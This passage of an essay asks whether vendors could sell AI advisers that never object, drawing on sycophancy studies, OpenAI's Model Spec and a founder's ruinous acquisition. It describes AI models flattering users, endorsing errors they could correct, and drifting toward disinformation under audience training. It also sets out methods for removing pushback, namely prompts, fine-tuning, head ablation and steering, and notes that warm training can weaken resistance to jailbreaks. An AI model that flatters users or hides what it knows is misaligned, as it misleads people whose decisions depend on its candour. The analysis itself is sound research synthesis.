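Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it, but none went as far as the version prompted to flatter users. Since 2024 the models have shown a small upward trend in sycophancy that could easily be chance (p = 0.136). Even if the trend were real and continued, they would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the flattering version.

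Researchers have suggested that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point", the level of validation that people like best. If so, a company that went further would lose customers, and competition would keep sycophancy at its current level.

### What the agreeable chatbot was up against

A smaller study by Naveed and Fain does much to reconcile the two results because it included both kinds of comparison. They used system prompts to give one model an objective persona that put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly sycophantic persona, and a strongly sycophantic one. The study also included a baseline with no special instructions.

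The strongly sycophantic persona came close to never objecting. When simulated users kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, its final answer was right only 8.7 per cent of the time, against 59.6 per cent for the baseline and 81.9 per cent for the objective persona. Naveed and Fain also presented the sycophantic persona with the same quarrels from each side in turn, and in 63 per cent of them it told both parties they were not at fault.

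Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, each with one of the personas. On average, they rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective persona than with any of the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. But they did not rate either sycophantic persona significantly higher than the baseline.

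One experiment, on one set of topics, reproduced both findings. People liked an agreeable assistant better than one that readily disagreed, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Making the assistant even more agreeable didn't make people like it more, which matches what Conlon and Schwardmann found. The study had only about 50 people for each persona, so it could easily have missed a small difference between the baseline and the flattering personas.

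A second study by Naveed and Fain suggests that users may not notice any harm. They had 198 people write two complaint emails and revise them with feedback from one of the personas. The finished emails were about equally good whichever persona had helped. But complaining about the wrong headphones is easy, and bad feedback on an acquisition would do the founder much more harm.

People might also want more support when discussing a quarrel with a friend than when forecasting a company's earnings. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on personal matters. In the study, 500 Americans described a situation in their own lives to three unlabelled chatbots and picked the one they most wanted to go on talking to. One chatbot agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. A majority,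 54.6 per cent, picked the one that agreed.

Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. However, the choices did not include an ordinary assistant. Models tend to agree even without instructions, so Ibrahim and colleagues made the neutral chatbot by using a second step to remove validating language from its replies, which left it colder than any assistant most people use.

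| Study | Subject | What the agreeable chatbot competed with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | A chatbot that condemned the user | People preferred the agreeable one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | A neutral chatbot without validation, and a challenging one | 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | An objective persona | People rated the agreeable ones higher for respect and satisfaction |
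| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | An ordinary assistant | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | A chatbot about as agreeable as ChatGPT | People slightly preferred the less flattering one |

In these experiments, people preferred an agreeable adviser whenever the alternative was cold or critical, but not when it was an ordinary assistant. None of the experiments compared an extreme flatterer with an ordinary assistant on personal conflicts, where people seem most likely to prefer extra flattery.

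### Whether people want the verdict or the warmth

A vendor might be able to satisfy some of this demand without giving up objections. In the experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which concerned politics, the enjoyment came mainly from the validating language. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models did not affect attitudes to four polarising issues, though models with openly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic prompts sometimes did. If people's enjoyment of advice also comes mainly from validating language, an adviser that objects warmly could keep many customers who would otherwise want one that never objects.

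One of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggests that a warm tone would not make people more willing to return to an adviser that objects. They wrote each reply in two styles, one warm and humanlike and the other neutral and machinelike. The verdict affected whether participants wanted to return, but the style made no significant difference. However, these participants were only imagining themselves in somebody else's quarrel. A person talking about her own company might care more about tone, or even more about the verdict.

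People may also want agreement only while they can mistake it for honest advice. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that participants praised the agreeable chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7 per cent of their comments on it, and the condemning one in 8 per cent. They suggest that preferences might shift if users could see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. The founder may want to hear that her plan is sound, but an adviser that would say so about any plan gives her no reason to believe it. A vendor might therefore sell more of these advisers by calling them "supportive" than by promising that they never object.

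### Why the average does not settle it

A vendor could do well by serving the few people who want extreme agreement, even if most dislike it. The hypothetical fine-tuner in the entry calculation needed only one customer per 10,000 people who take advice from AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured only a mild dislike of extra flattery, and it drove few people away. Participants chose to keep the chatbot they had just used about 65 per cent of the time overall, and the flattering version lowered that rate by only 1.5 points. They therefore kept the flattering version after well over half of their conversations with it. They may have done so because it had worked well enough and they didn't know how the other chatbot would behave, so the result doesn't show that most people want a flatterer.

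Some participants could also have preferred the flattering version despite the average drop of 1.5 points. If a tenth of them were 20 points more likely to keep it and everyone else was 3.9 points less likely, the average would still fall by 1.5 points. The "bliss point" has the same weakness, because the level that suits the average user may suit hardly anyone exactly. Participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did not share a single preferred level. The agreeable chatbot was picked by 54.6 per cent, and the rest picked one of the others, some because they thought the challenging one gave the most objective advice.

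The group of people who want an adviser that never objects could be large enough to support a small vendor but too small for any of these experiments to detect. If one person in 10,000 wanted such an adviser, a random sample of 1,510 people would have about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Conlon and Schwardmann also did not offer participants such an adviser, since almost a quarter of the considerations that their flattering version raised went against the participant's leaning.

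A more serious doubt about the niche is that ordinary assistants already agree with people often, and many are free. A user who merely enjoys encouragement has little reason to pay for more. The paying customers would have to be people who want more agreement than ordinary assistants give.

If ordinary assistants object more often to bad plans than to good ones, the people who run into objections, and so have a reason to look elsewhere, will disproportionately be people with bad plans. A founder planning a sensible acquisition may never learn that her adviser can object, while one whose deal would leave her $11 million short each year is more likely to learn this and to want a different adviser. Demand for an adviser that never objects could therefore be small overall but concentrated among the people who most need a warning.

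### Evidence about the keenest buyers

Participants in these experiments never had to pay for agreement. The choice that Conlon and Schwardmann offered came closest to a purchase, but it was free and affected only one later conversation. Someone who would pick a flatterer for free might not pay $10 a month for one. The experiments therefore leave open how many people would pay for an adviser that never objects, and how much.

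Users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and some people pay for companion apps. Both facts suggest that some people become strongly attached to an AI, but much of that attachment could come from warmth, familiarity or companionship rather than from the AI never objecting.

Heavy users of AI, a plausible niche for an adviser that never objects, may be no keener on agreement than anyone else. Cheng and colleagues tested whether AI use, personality or demographics changed how strongly agreement affected trust and willingness to return, and found no significant differences, although such tests can miss a small group with an unusual taste. Compared with other people in Conlon and Schwardmann's data, those who used AI at least weekly found the chatbots considerably more useful and enjoyable, and their choices moved further from their initial leanings after they talked to the ordinary version.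 That is reassuring about their decisions, but it doesn't show whether they would have preferred the flatterer.

The appeal seems to last beyond a first conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with the same type of chatbot. Participants discussed questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated the conversations as more helpful and felt better afterwards. They also felt more understood over time, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. A subscription business needs customers who stay satisfied, but many people take longer than three weeks to regret a decision.

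The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the research teams singled out people who run companies. They recruited American adults, largely through Prolific. Executives might want accurate advice more than these participants did, or less. The founder has $200 million at stake, whereas the participants who made economic decisions were mostly playing for bonuses of a few dollars, so she has far more reason to want accurate advice. But she also loves her plan and may have spent months on it, whereas the participants had formed their leanings only moments before. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved.

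Krafton's chief executive turned to an AI adviser against his lawyers' advice, but he used ChatGPT, an ordinary product. This suggests he wanted to get around objections, but it isn't evidence that he would have paid for an adviser that never raised any.

It is therefore fairly safe to assume that enough people want an adviser that never objects if a vendor needs only a few thousand buyers. A majority picked the agreeable chatbot for personal matters, and people rated an assistant that hardly ever held its ground about as highly as an ordinary one. A purpose-built frontier model would need far more buyers to recover its cost, a third of the market in the earlier example. Demand on that scale is much harder to believe in when extra flattery doesn't make an assistant more appealing to the average user.

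## What it costs to train pushback out of a model

The hypothetical fine-tuner needed only 5,000 subscribers because its fixed costs were $300,000 a year. If removing objections cost several million dollars, or left the model unable to draft a decent offer letter, a few thousand subscribers couldn't keep the company in business. But a company that trains its model to please people may get agreement without trying, and have to pay to make the model object.

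### Agreement as a by-product

Companies often finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to mark replies that agree with them as better, the chatbot learns to agree with its users.

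In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied people's choices between 15,000 pairs of replies from a data set published by Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then worked out which features predicted the choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies.

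When a user stated a misconception, the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

But human approval is not the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, although flattering feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased during that training. When they instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

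Researchers at Meta have since found that the pull towards agreement depends heavily on whose approval a company collects. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three sets of human comparisons. For each set, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data and 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers judgements from five countries to study differences in values.

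Much of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so people there slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. A vendor that wants pushback may therefore get some by choosing its raters carefully. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the three data sets, so they haven't shown how much pushback this would produce.

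Commercial models also differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. The Meta team sent 14 of them about 3,300 messages written to invite agreement. When the models had no other information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. The lowest rates probably reflect deliberate work by the models' makers. A vendor of advisers that never object could skip that work, but it would still need to make its model more agreeable, because even the most agreeable of the 14 avoided inappropriate agreement more than half the time.

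### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model learns from the customers it is trying to win. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different persona, read two versions of each text and chose one. They then trained the models on the winning versions and, in the runs below, on the audience's reasons as well. Another model checked the results for misbehaviour.

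| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misbehaviour measured | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
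| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent after training, an increase of 188.6 per cent and the paper's most striking figure. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training. Most other kinds of misbehaviour rose a little, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou checked one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons.

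None of these tasks involved a principal with a bad plan, so the experiment doesn't measure whether models became less likely to object to one. It does make it plausible that a company could drift towards telling customers what they want to hear without deciding to. The drift was small, however, and producing an adviser that never objects would take much more of it.

The Meta researchers found a similarly slow drift when training rewarded agreement more directly. They had Claude write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and used the rules to train versions of a small Llama model. The rule for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the models trained towards these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent for models trained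 towards the opposite values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, training sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

### Asking for agreement

A vendor that wants its model to agree with users can start by changing the prompt. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave a small Llama model opposing user opinions on 25 topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, and told it that it was a friend having a casual conversation. On the seven topics where the model tended to agree with both sides, its average rate of agreement was 93 per cent. It agreed 5 per cent of the time when Buchan put the same opinions in neutral wording, and 2 per cent when he told it to answer as an expert giving an honest assessment.

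Buchan chose the seven topics behind the 93 per cent figure because the model tended to agree with both sides on them, so the figure is not typical of all 25 topics. Most of the seven were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee. On settled facts, the "friend" agreed with false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6 per cent of the time. A casual framing was enough to make the model agree about tea, but not to make it agree with every claim.

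Blunter instructions have a larger effect. Conlon and Schwardmann's one-sentence addition raised the share of supporting considerations from 62 to 77 per cent. Naveed and Fain also needed only a system prompt to create their strongly sycophantic persona, which rarely kept its position when challenged.

A principal can also get more agreement without asking for it. In the Meta tests, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent of messages that signalled a lot. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the overall rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase across the 14 models ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. Some assistants build such profiles from past conversations, so the founder's adviser could become less likely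 to object as it stores more about her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users and caution that real profiles may be patchier.

### Changing the model itself

Fine-tuning a model costs more than giving it an instruction, but a small firm can still afford it. The best public example is an Oxford study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, without changing their meaning or facts, and then trained five models on the results. For the open-weight models, they needed only two high-end processors, or three for the largest. They trained the fifth model, GPT-4o, through a paid OpenAI service. A vendor of advisers that never object could use the same method, with replies rewritten to approve of whatever the user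 proposes. Developers can also train refusals out of open-weight models.

A third route is to alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. In a method called steering, engineers add a fixed set of numbers at one stage of the calculation to push replies towards or away from agreement. They can also switch off particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Neither method takes much computing. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran each analysis in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* on a single graphics processor in under four hours. The main expense is hiring people who can find the right components. Those people also need access to the model's parameters, which frontier vendors keep private.

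### Whether pushback is part of competence

Any of these methods may cost the vendor little and still produce a poor adviser. To tell the founder that her deal will fail, an adviser has to notice that $5 million of earnings can't cover $16 million of interest. It needs the same ability to catch a mistake in its own cash-flow forecast or a dangerous clause in the rival's contract. If training an adviser not to object also weakens its ability to notice problems, the vendor's customers will get an adviser that is worse at all of these tasks.

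The Oxford results give this objection real support. Compared with the original models, the warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four sets of questions:

| Questions | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of 4 to 35 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points. The rise was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

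A vendor of supporters would accept some of these errors, because an adviser that endorses its user's wrong beliefs is the product. But the 7.4-point average increase in errors comes from questions in which the user expressed no belief, so the models became less accurate even when there was nothing to agree with. Fine-tuning itself was not the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

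Buchan found a related side effect when he steered his Llama model the other way, towards disagreement. This removed nearly nine-tenths of its agreement on the seven topics where it had agreed with both sides, but also a fifth of its agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. With neutral wording and weaker steering, agreement with correct statements fell from 100 to 70 per cent. The method evidently can't separate deferring to the user from agreeing with what is true. Steering towards agreement might be just as imprecise, but Buchan didn't try it. The much smaller loss on facts suggests that the two kinds of agreement are at least partly separate.

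Training a model to be agreeable may also affect behaviour unrelated to advice. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that training for warmth makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into producing harmful material. The Oxford team, however, found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Both findings could be right if warm models refuse plain requests but give in to clever ones. Cheung and Yang suspect that the choice of training examples may be at fault and propose pairing disagreeable users with warm, calming replies.

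Ibrahim and colleagues mention another line of research that suggests a greater risk for vendors of advisers that never object. In that research, training on a narrow set of bad advice led models to make illegal recommendations or express disturbing views on other subjects. Conversations that approve ruinous acquisitions are also bad advice, so a vendor that uses them to train an adviser to back a founder's deal might end up with one that also suggests she hide the debt from her lenders.

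### Knowing and not saying

However, a model may keep its knowledge and just not express it. This is certain when a system prompt suppresses the objections, because the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and deleting it restores the model's original behavior.

Sharma and colleagues showed that ordinary assistants also repeat errors they could correct. They chose 15 famous poems that the assistants could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis of each while naming the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with the mistake, and one discussed John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath.

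Even the Oxford models kept most of their general ability. They did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A buyer who compared such scores would see little difference between a warm model and its original, and would miss the extra errors on medical questions.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can lose pushback without losing factual accuracy. In 12 open-weight models, Pandey found a small set of attention heads that signal that a statement is false, both when the model assesses the statement alone and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing those heads in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, raised its sycophancy rate from 28 to 81 per cent, while its factual accuracy barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent.

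Chen and colleagues reached a compatible result. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found early attention heads that carry the user's stated opinion to the point where the model forms its answer. Switching those heads off removed most of the sycophancy in the main model they studied and left its accuracy largely intact. The heads worked much the same way whether the user named the answer or only described it. But when a user just asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads suppressed the model's original, correct answer. An engineer who wants to control how a model responds to pressure would therefore have to deal with more than one mechanism.

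Chen and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a silent adviser would keep using the correct information it has. In their experiments, the user's opinion took effect before the model had retrieved an answer, and the later heads then retrieved the wrong answer instead of the right one. If the founder's $15 million profit forecast entered a supporter's calculations this way, the supporter would build the financing plan on her forecast, rather than privately working from the true $5 million loss while sparing her feelings.

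So a model can lose its pushback and stay competent, at least if it is a small model answering factual questions. Nobody has shown this for a frontier model giving strategic advice, and fine-tuning, the method most vendors would use, did some damage in the Oxford study. That damage would add to the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones. It is far too small to keep a supporter off the market, but it makes it harder for one to match the best advisers. A more skilled vendor could probably reduce it by mixing in examples that reward accuracy whenever the user has expressed no view.

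### Code and life advice

How much a vendor suffers for this damage depends on whether its customers notice. They would notice fastest in programming, which Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test. Suppose the founder's developers write billing code that charges every customer twice and ask an assistant whether it is ready for release. If the assistant approves the code, the developers will discover the mistake when the first test fails or the first customers complain. They would soon stop paying for the assistant.

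A coding assistant could avoid this by correcting the error without comment, which would let it stay competent and still never object. That works when the mistake is in the code but not when it is in the instruction. If the founder orders the team to store customers' passwords unencrypted, an obedient assistant will write a program that passes every test but leaves the passwords readable to anyone who steals them. To protect her, the assistant would have to either disobey or object.

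Life advice usually can't be tested. A man who asks whether to stop speaking to his brother over an unpaid loan, and is told he should, never finds out what would have happened if he had called, and he may well be pleased with the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models are more likely to affirm users in personal matters when they shouldn't. A vendor could sell such a model for years without a customer tracing any harm to it.

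The acquisition falls somewhere between the two. The founder and her bankers can check the offer letter and the loan schedule the same afternoon, so a supporter that got them wrong would lose her as a customer at once. The $11 million shortfall appears a year later. By then it is too late to cancel the loan, and although she can still cancel her subscription, she may blame the economy or the rival's managers before she blames the adviser. Her vendor therefore has good reason to keep the adviser's arithmetic accurate, but much less reason to make sure it warns her about the shortfall.

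## Whether a few frontier vendors can withhold it

A vendor can stop a model from objecting with a system prompt or a modest fine-tuning run, but it needs a model to start from. If the best models come from a few companies, and most AI products run on them, those companies could forbid their customers to turn objections off. Every coaching app and corporate chatbot built on their models would then warn its users about ruinous plans, even if the firm selling it didn't want that.

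MacAskill and Davidson refer to this kind of control in their footnote about the makers of the underlying models. In the earlier example of 300 vendors, the possibility of a ban by one shared supplier sharply reduced the odds that any vendor would offer an adviser that never objects.

Market concentration protects some people much better than others. If four vendors with 95 per cent of the market all made their models object to bad plans, nearly everyone who uses whatever adviser comes with their phone or office software would get warnings. But a founder who wants to buy her rival without hearing objections would only have to find a fifth vendor. High market shares therefore make it less likely that most people will use a never-objecting adviser, but hardly less likely that one will exist.

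The four vendors would also have to use their power to withhold advisers that never object. A vendor sets a minimum level of candour only if it makes a rule that no customer can switch off, because customers can override a default with a different instruction.

### OpenAI's rule against sycophancy

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a long public document called the Model Spec. Each rule has a level of authority, which determines who can set it aside. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) used five levels:

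| Level | How a customer can set the rule aside | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | No customer can | The model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI |
| System | No customer can, though OpenAI can | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The company building the product can, but its users can't | A recipe app's instruction to discuss only food |
| User | The developer or the user can, by an explicit instruction | "Don't be sycophantic" and "Do not lie" |
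| Guideline | The context alone can be enough | Avoid swearing |

By default, OpenAI's model should tell the founder about her interest bill. OpenAI wants the model to act as a "firm sounding board" when users ask for criticism of their ideas, and to give the same facts however they phrase the question. In one example, a user shares a haiku that breaks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A reply that only praises the poem counts as a violation because it doesn't mention the pattern. In another, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the model must not assure him that she will. The rule against lying also covers leaving out information that would materially change the user's understanding.

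But both rules sit at the user level, so the founder can switch them off, though only with an explicit instruction such as "back my decisions and leave out criticism". Her obvious love of the plan isn't enough. A guideline, by contrast, can be lifted implicitly. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning swearing.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults, and argues that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't drift without anyone noticing. If a user wants the model to take a different stance, an explicit instruction keeps the change visible, so a founder who has told her adviser to agree with her at least knows why it does.

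This reasoning works less well when the developer gives the instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know what a developer has told the model. A firm could sell an "executive coach" with instructions never to criticise, and the founder would get a supporter without having asked for one. A developer's instructions can also override a user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has named its bot Fred and doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. The model is supposed to deflect questions about this, even if the user tells it to ignore its instructions.

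OpenAI adds that misleading people with a model's output may breach its usage policies, the separate rules on what customers may do with its products. These policies might prohibit a firm from selling an AI supporter as an impartial adviser. They seem less likely to apply to a firm that openly advertises a supporter, or to a founder who writes the prompt herself, because neither misleads anyone.

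The root rules, which no customer can change, mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. A legal acquisition that bankrupts a software company is none of these. One root-level section is closer to the founder's case. It permits the model to object, but doesn't require it to, by comparing it to a conscientious employee who shouldn't say yes to everything and "may politely push back" when a request runs against the user's interests.

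Researchers have already used the freedom OpenAI gives its customers. Conlon and Schwardmann made two OpenAI models more flattering with a one-sentence instruction, and the Oxford team trained GPT-4o to be warmer through OpenAI's paid service. But the answers from Conlon and Schwardmann's flattering version still included some points against the participant's leaning. The model's training evidently left it with some candour that one sentence didn't remove, although a longer or blunter prompt might have.

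OpenAI expects the market to discipline developers who abuse their freedom, suggesting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". That is plausible when users want a more open or more honest product. But the founder would find a developer restrictive if its adviser insisted on objecting, so the same competition would push developers towards selling her an adviser that supports her.

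### The update of October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is reorganised around five values, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Under this value, the model should work out what people intend and value, not just follow their words literally.

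A model that tries to work out what the founder wants might conclude that she wants approval. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI lets users and developers explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not infer that preference from what it thinks someone wants to hear. The rule addresses a weakness seen in the Meta tests, where models agreed inappropriately more often when they had a profile of the user.

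In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sums up OpenAI's position as warning people who are about to do something stupid and then letting them do it. In a passage he quotes, OpenAI criticises models that optimise "for immediate approval" and comes close to defining what it means to object without refusing. It wants the model to consider how a user might respond to consequences she has overlooked, and to raise them where appropriate, without treating its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

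But Mowshowitz also finds that the hierarchy of authority is fundamentally unchanged and that users can still explicitly override user-level principles. OpenAI has described good advice more fully but still lets customers decline it.

The update also shows how easily a vendor can weaken a minimum standard it has set. OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects, such as deleting a user's files, from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that it may make no practical difference. The rule covers actions, not advice, but OpenAI could demote a root-level rule on candour just as easily.

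OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that the form of a reply should suit each user's language, culture and preferences. Infobae reports that the model should still approach questions objectively, so in principle the founder can have a warmer adviser that gives the same verdict. The Oxford experiment suggests that it is hard to train a model to be warmer without also changing its verdicts.

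### What the vendors promise about their own products

OpenAI sets stricter rules for itself in ChatGPT than for its customers. According to the 2025 version of the Spec, customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT should never override any principle above the guideline level. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity, and says it is committed to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time spent on the site.

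The first promise seems to conflict with the rule that a user can switch off the ban on sycophancy. The most natural reading is that features such as memory must not make the model more sycophantic without the user's knowledge, but she can still turn off the ban with a direct instruction. This reading doesn't clearly cover a request she typed once into a settings page and forgot.

These promises don't extend to companies that build on OpenAI's models or to administrators of an organisation's ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI encourages both to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. The founder's own IT department could therefore configure a more agreeable ChatGPT for the whole company, including her finance director, who might be the only person there to welcome an objection.

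Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour in *Claude's Constitution*, which they say plays a crucial part in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Candour that is part of a model's whole character might hold up better against a customer's instructions than a rule with a listed exception, but it might also make the outcome harder to predict.

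Models follow their vendors' written guidelines imperfectly, so customers can get sycophantic replies without switching anything off. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

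OpenAI gives several reasons why its models also fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. It can't cover every situation, and a model may behave well in training for reasons that don't carry over to new cases. OpenAI has published a set of tests for the Spec and reports that newer models comply better, but this is the company's assessment of its own models.

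A vendor's commercial goals can matter more than these technical limits. An essay on jasmi.news, written soon after GPT-4o became conspicuously flattering in April 2025, argues that OpenAI was always able to make the model flatter less, and eventually did. According to the essay, the obstacle was that companies ship the changes that users reward with a thumbs up. If that is right, frontier vendors have considerable control over how much their models object, but they face the same pressures as smaller firms to weaken those objections.

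### Could a vendor make objections compulsory?

OpenAI could move its rule against sycophancy to the root level. The founder's instruction to back all her decisions would then have no effect, and neither would the executive coach's secret instruction never to criticise.

Many people have good reasons to ask for one-sided text. A lawyer needs a brief that argues only for the client, and a novelist may want a courtier who praises a foolish king. OpenAI lets a user ask for invented government statistics for a satirical article, because readers don't expect satire to be accurate. A compulsory rule would need exceptions for such requests, and the founder could use them. She could ask for the strongest case for the acquisition, to present to her board, and receive a memo that omits the interest bill even though every figure in it is true.

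A vendor could respond by requiring its model to put a warning outside the memo. The model would write what she asked for and add a sentence saying that the interest would exceed the combined company's earnings. The plain objector does much the same when it drafts her offer letter. This requirement would barely affect the lawyer and the novelist, so it is probably the strictest one a vendor could enforce without making its product much less useful.

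Even that floor would apply only within the vendor's own system. When a developer builds an app on a frontier model, the reply goes to the developer's software before it reaches the user. The developer can delete the warning, or have a second, cheaper model rewrite the reply without it. Ibrahim and colleagues used a similar second step to remove validating language from a chatbot's replies, and removing criticism should be no harder. To prevent this, the vendor would have to ban it by contract and inspect what its customers show their users.

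OpenAI has also given reasons for not wanting this kind of power. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply helps with the plan, while a reply that dwells on the need to justify the business ethically counts as a violation. Warning that the business will lose money is different from moralizing about smoking, but a company that worries about preaching to its customers is unlikely to make objections compulsory.

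Another reason to be wary of compulsory rules from a few vendors is that a company that can make every product built on its model more candid can also slant them all in the same direction. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The jasmi.news essay describes Grok as aligned with its owner, Elon Musk, and not with the users who had asked it something else.

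### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

A company that sells AI advisers that never object depends on other companies besides frontier vendors. It may rent computers from a cloud host, download its model from an online repository, reach customers through an app store and collect their money through a payment firm. Any of these companies could stop doing business with it.

Recognising the product is the harder problem. A reviewer can identify a sexual image, or instructions for making a bomb, from a single output. The reviewer would have to test an adviser on both good and bad plans to recognise that it never objects. An app store that examined the founder's adviser would find an encouraging business coach, and the payment firm would see only monthly subscriptions to business software.

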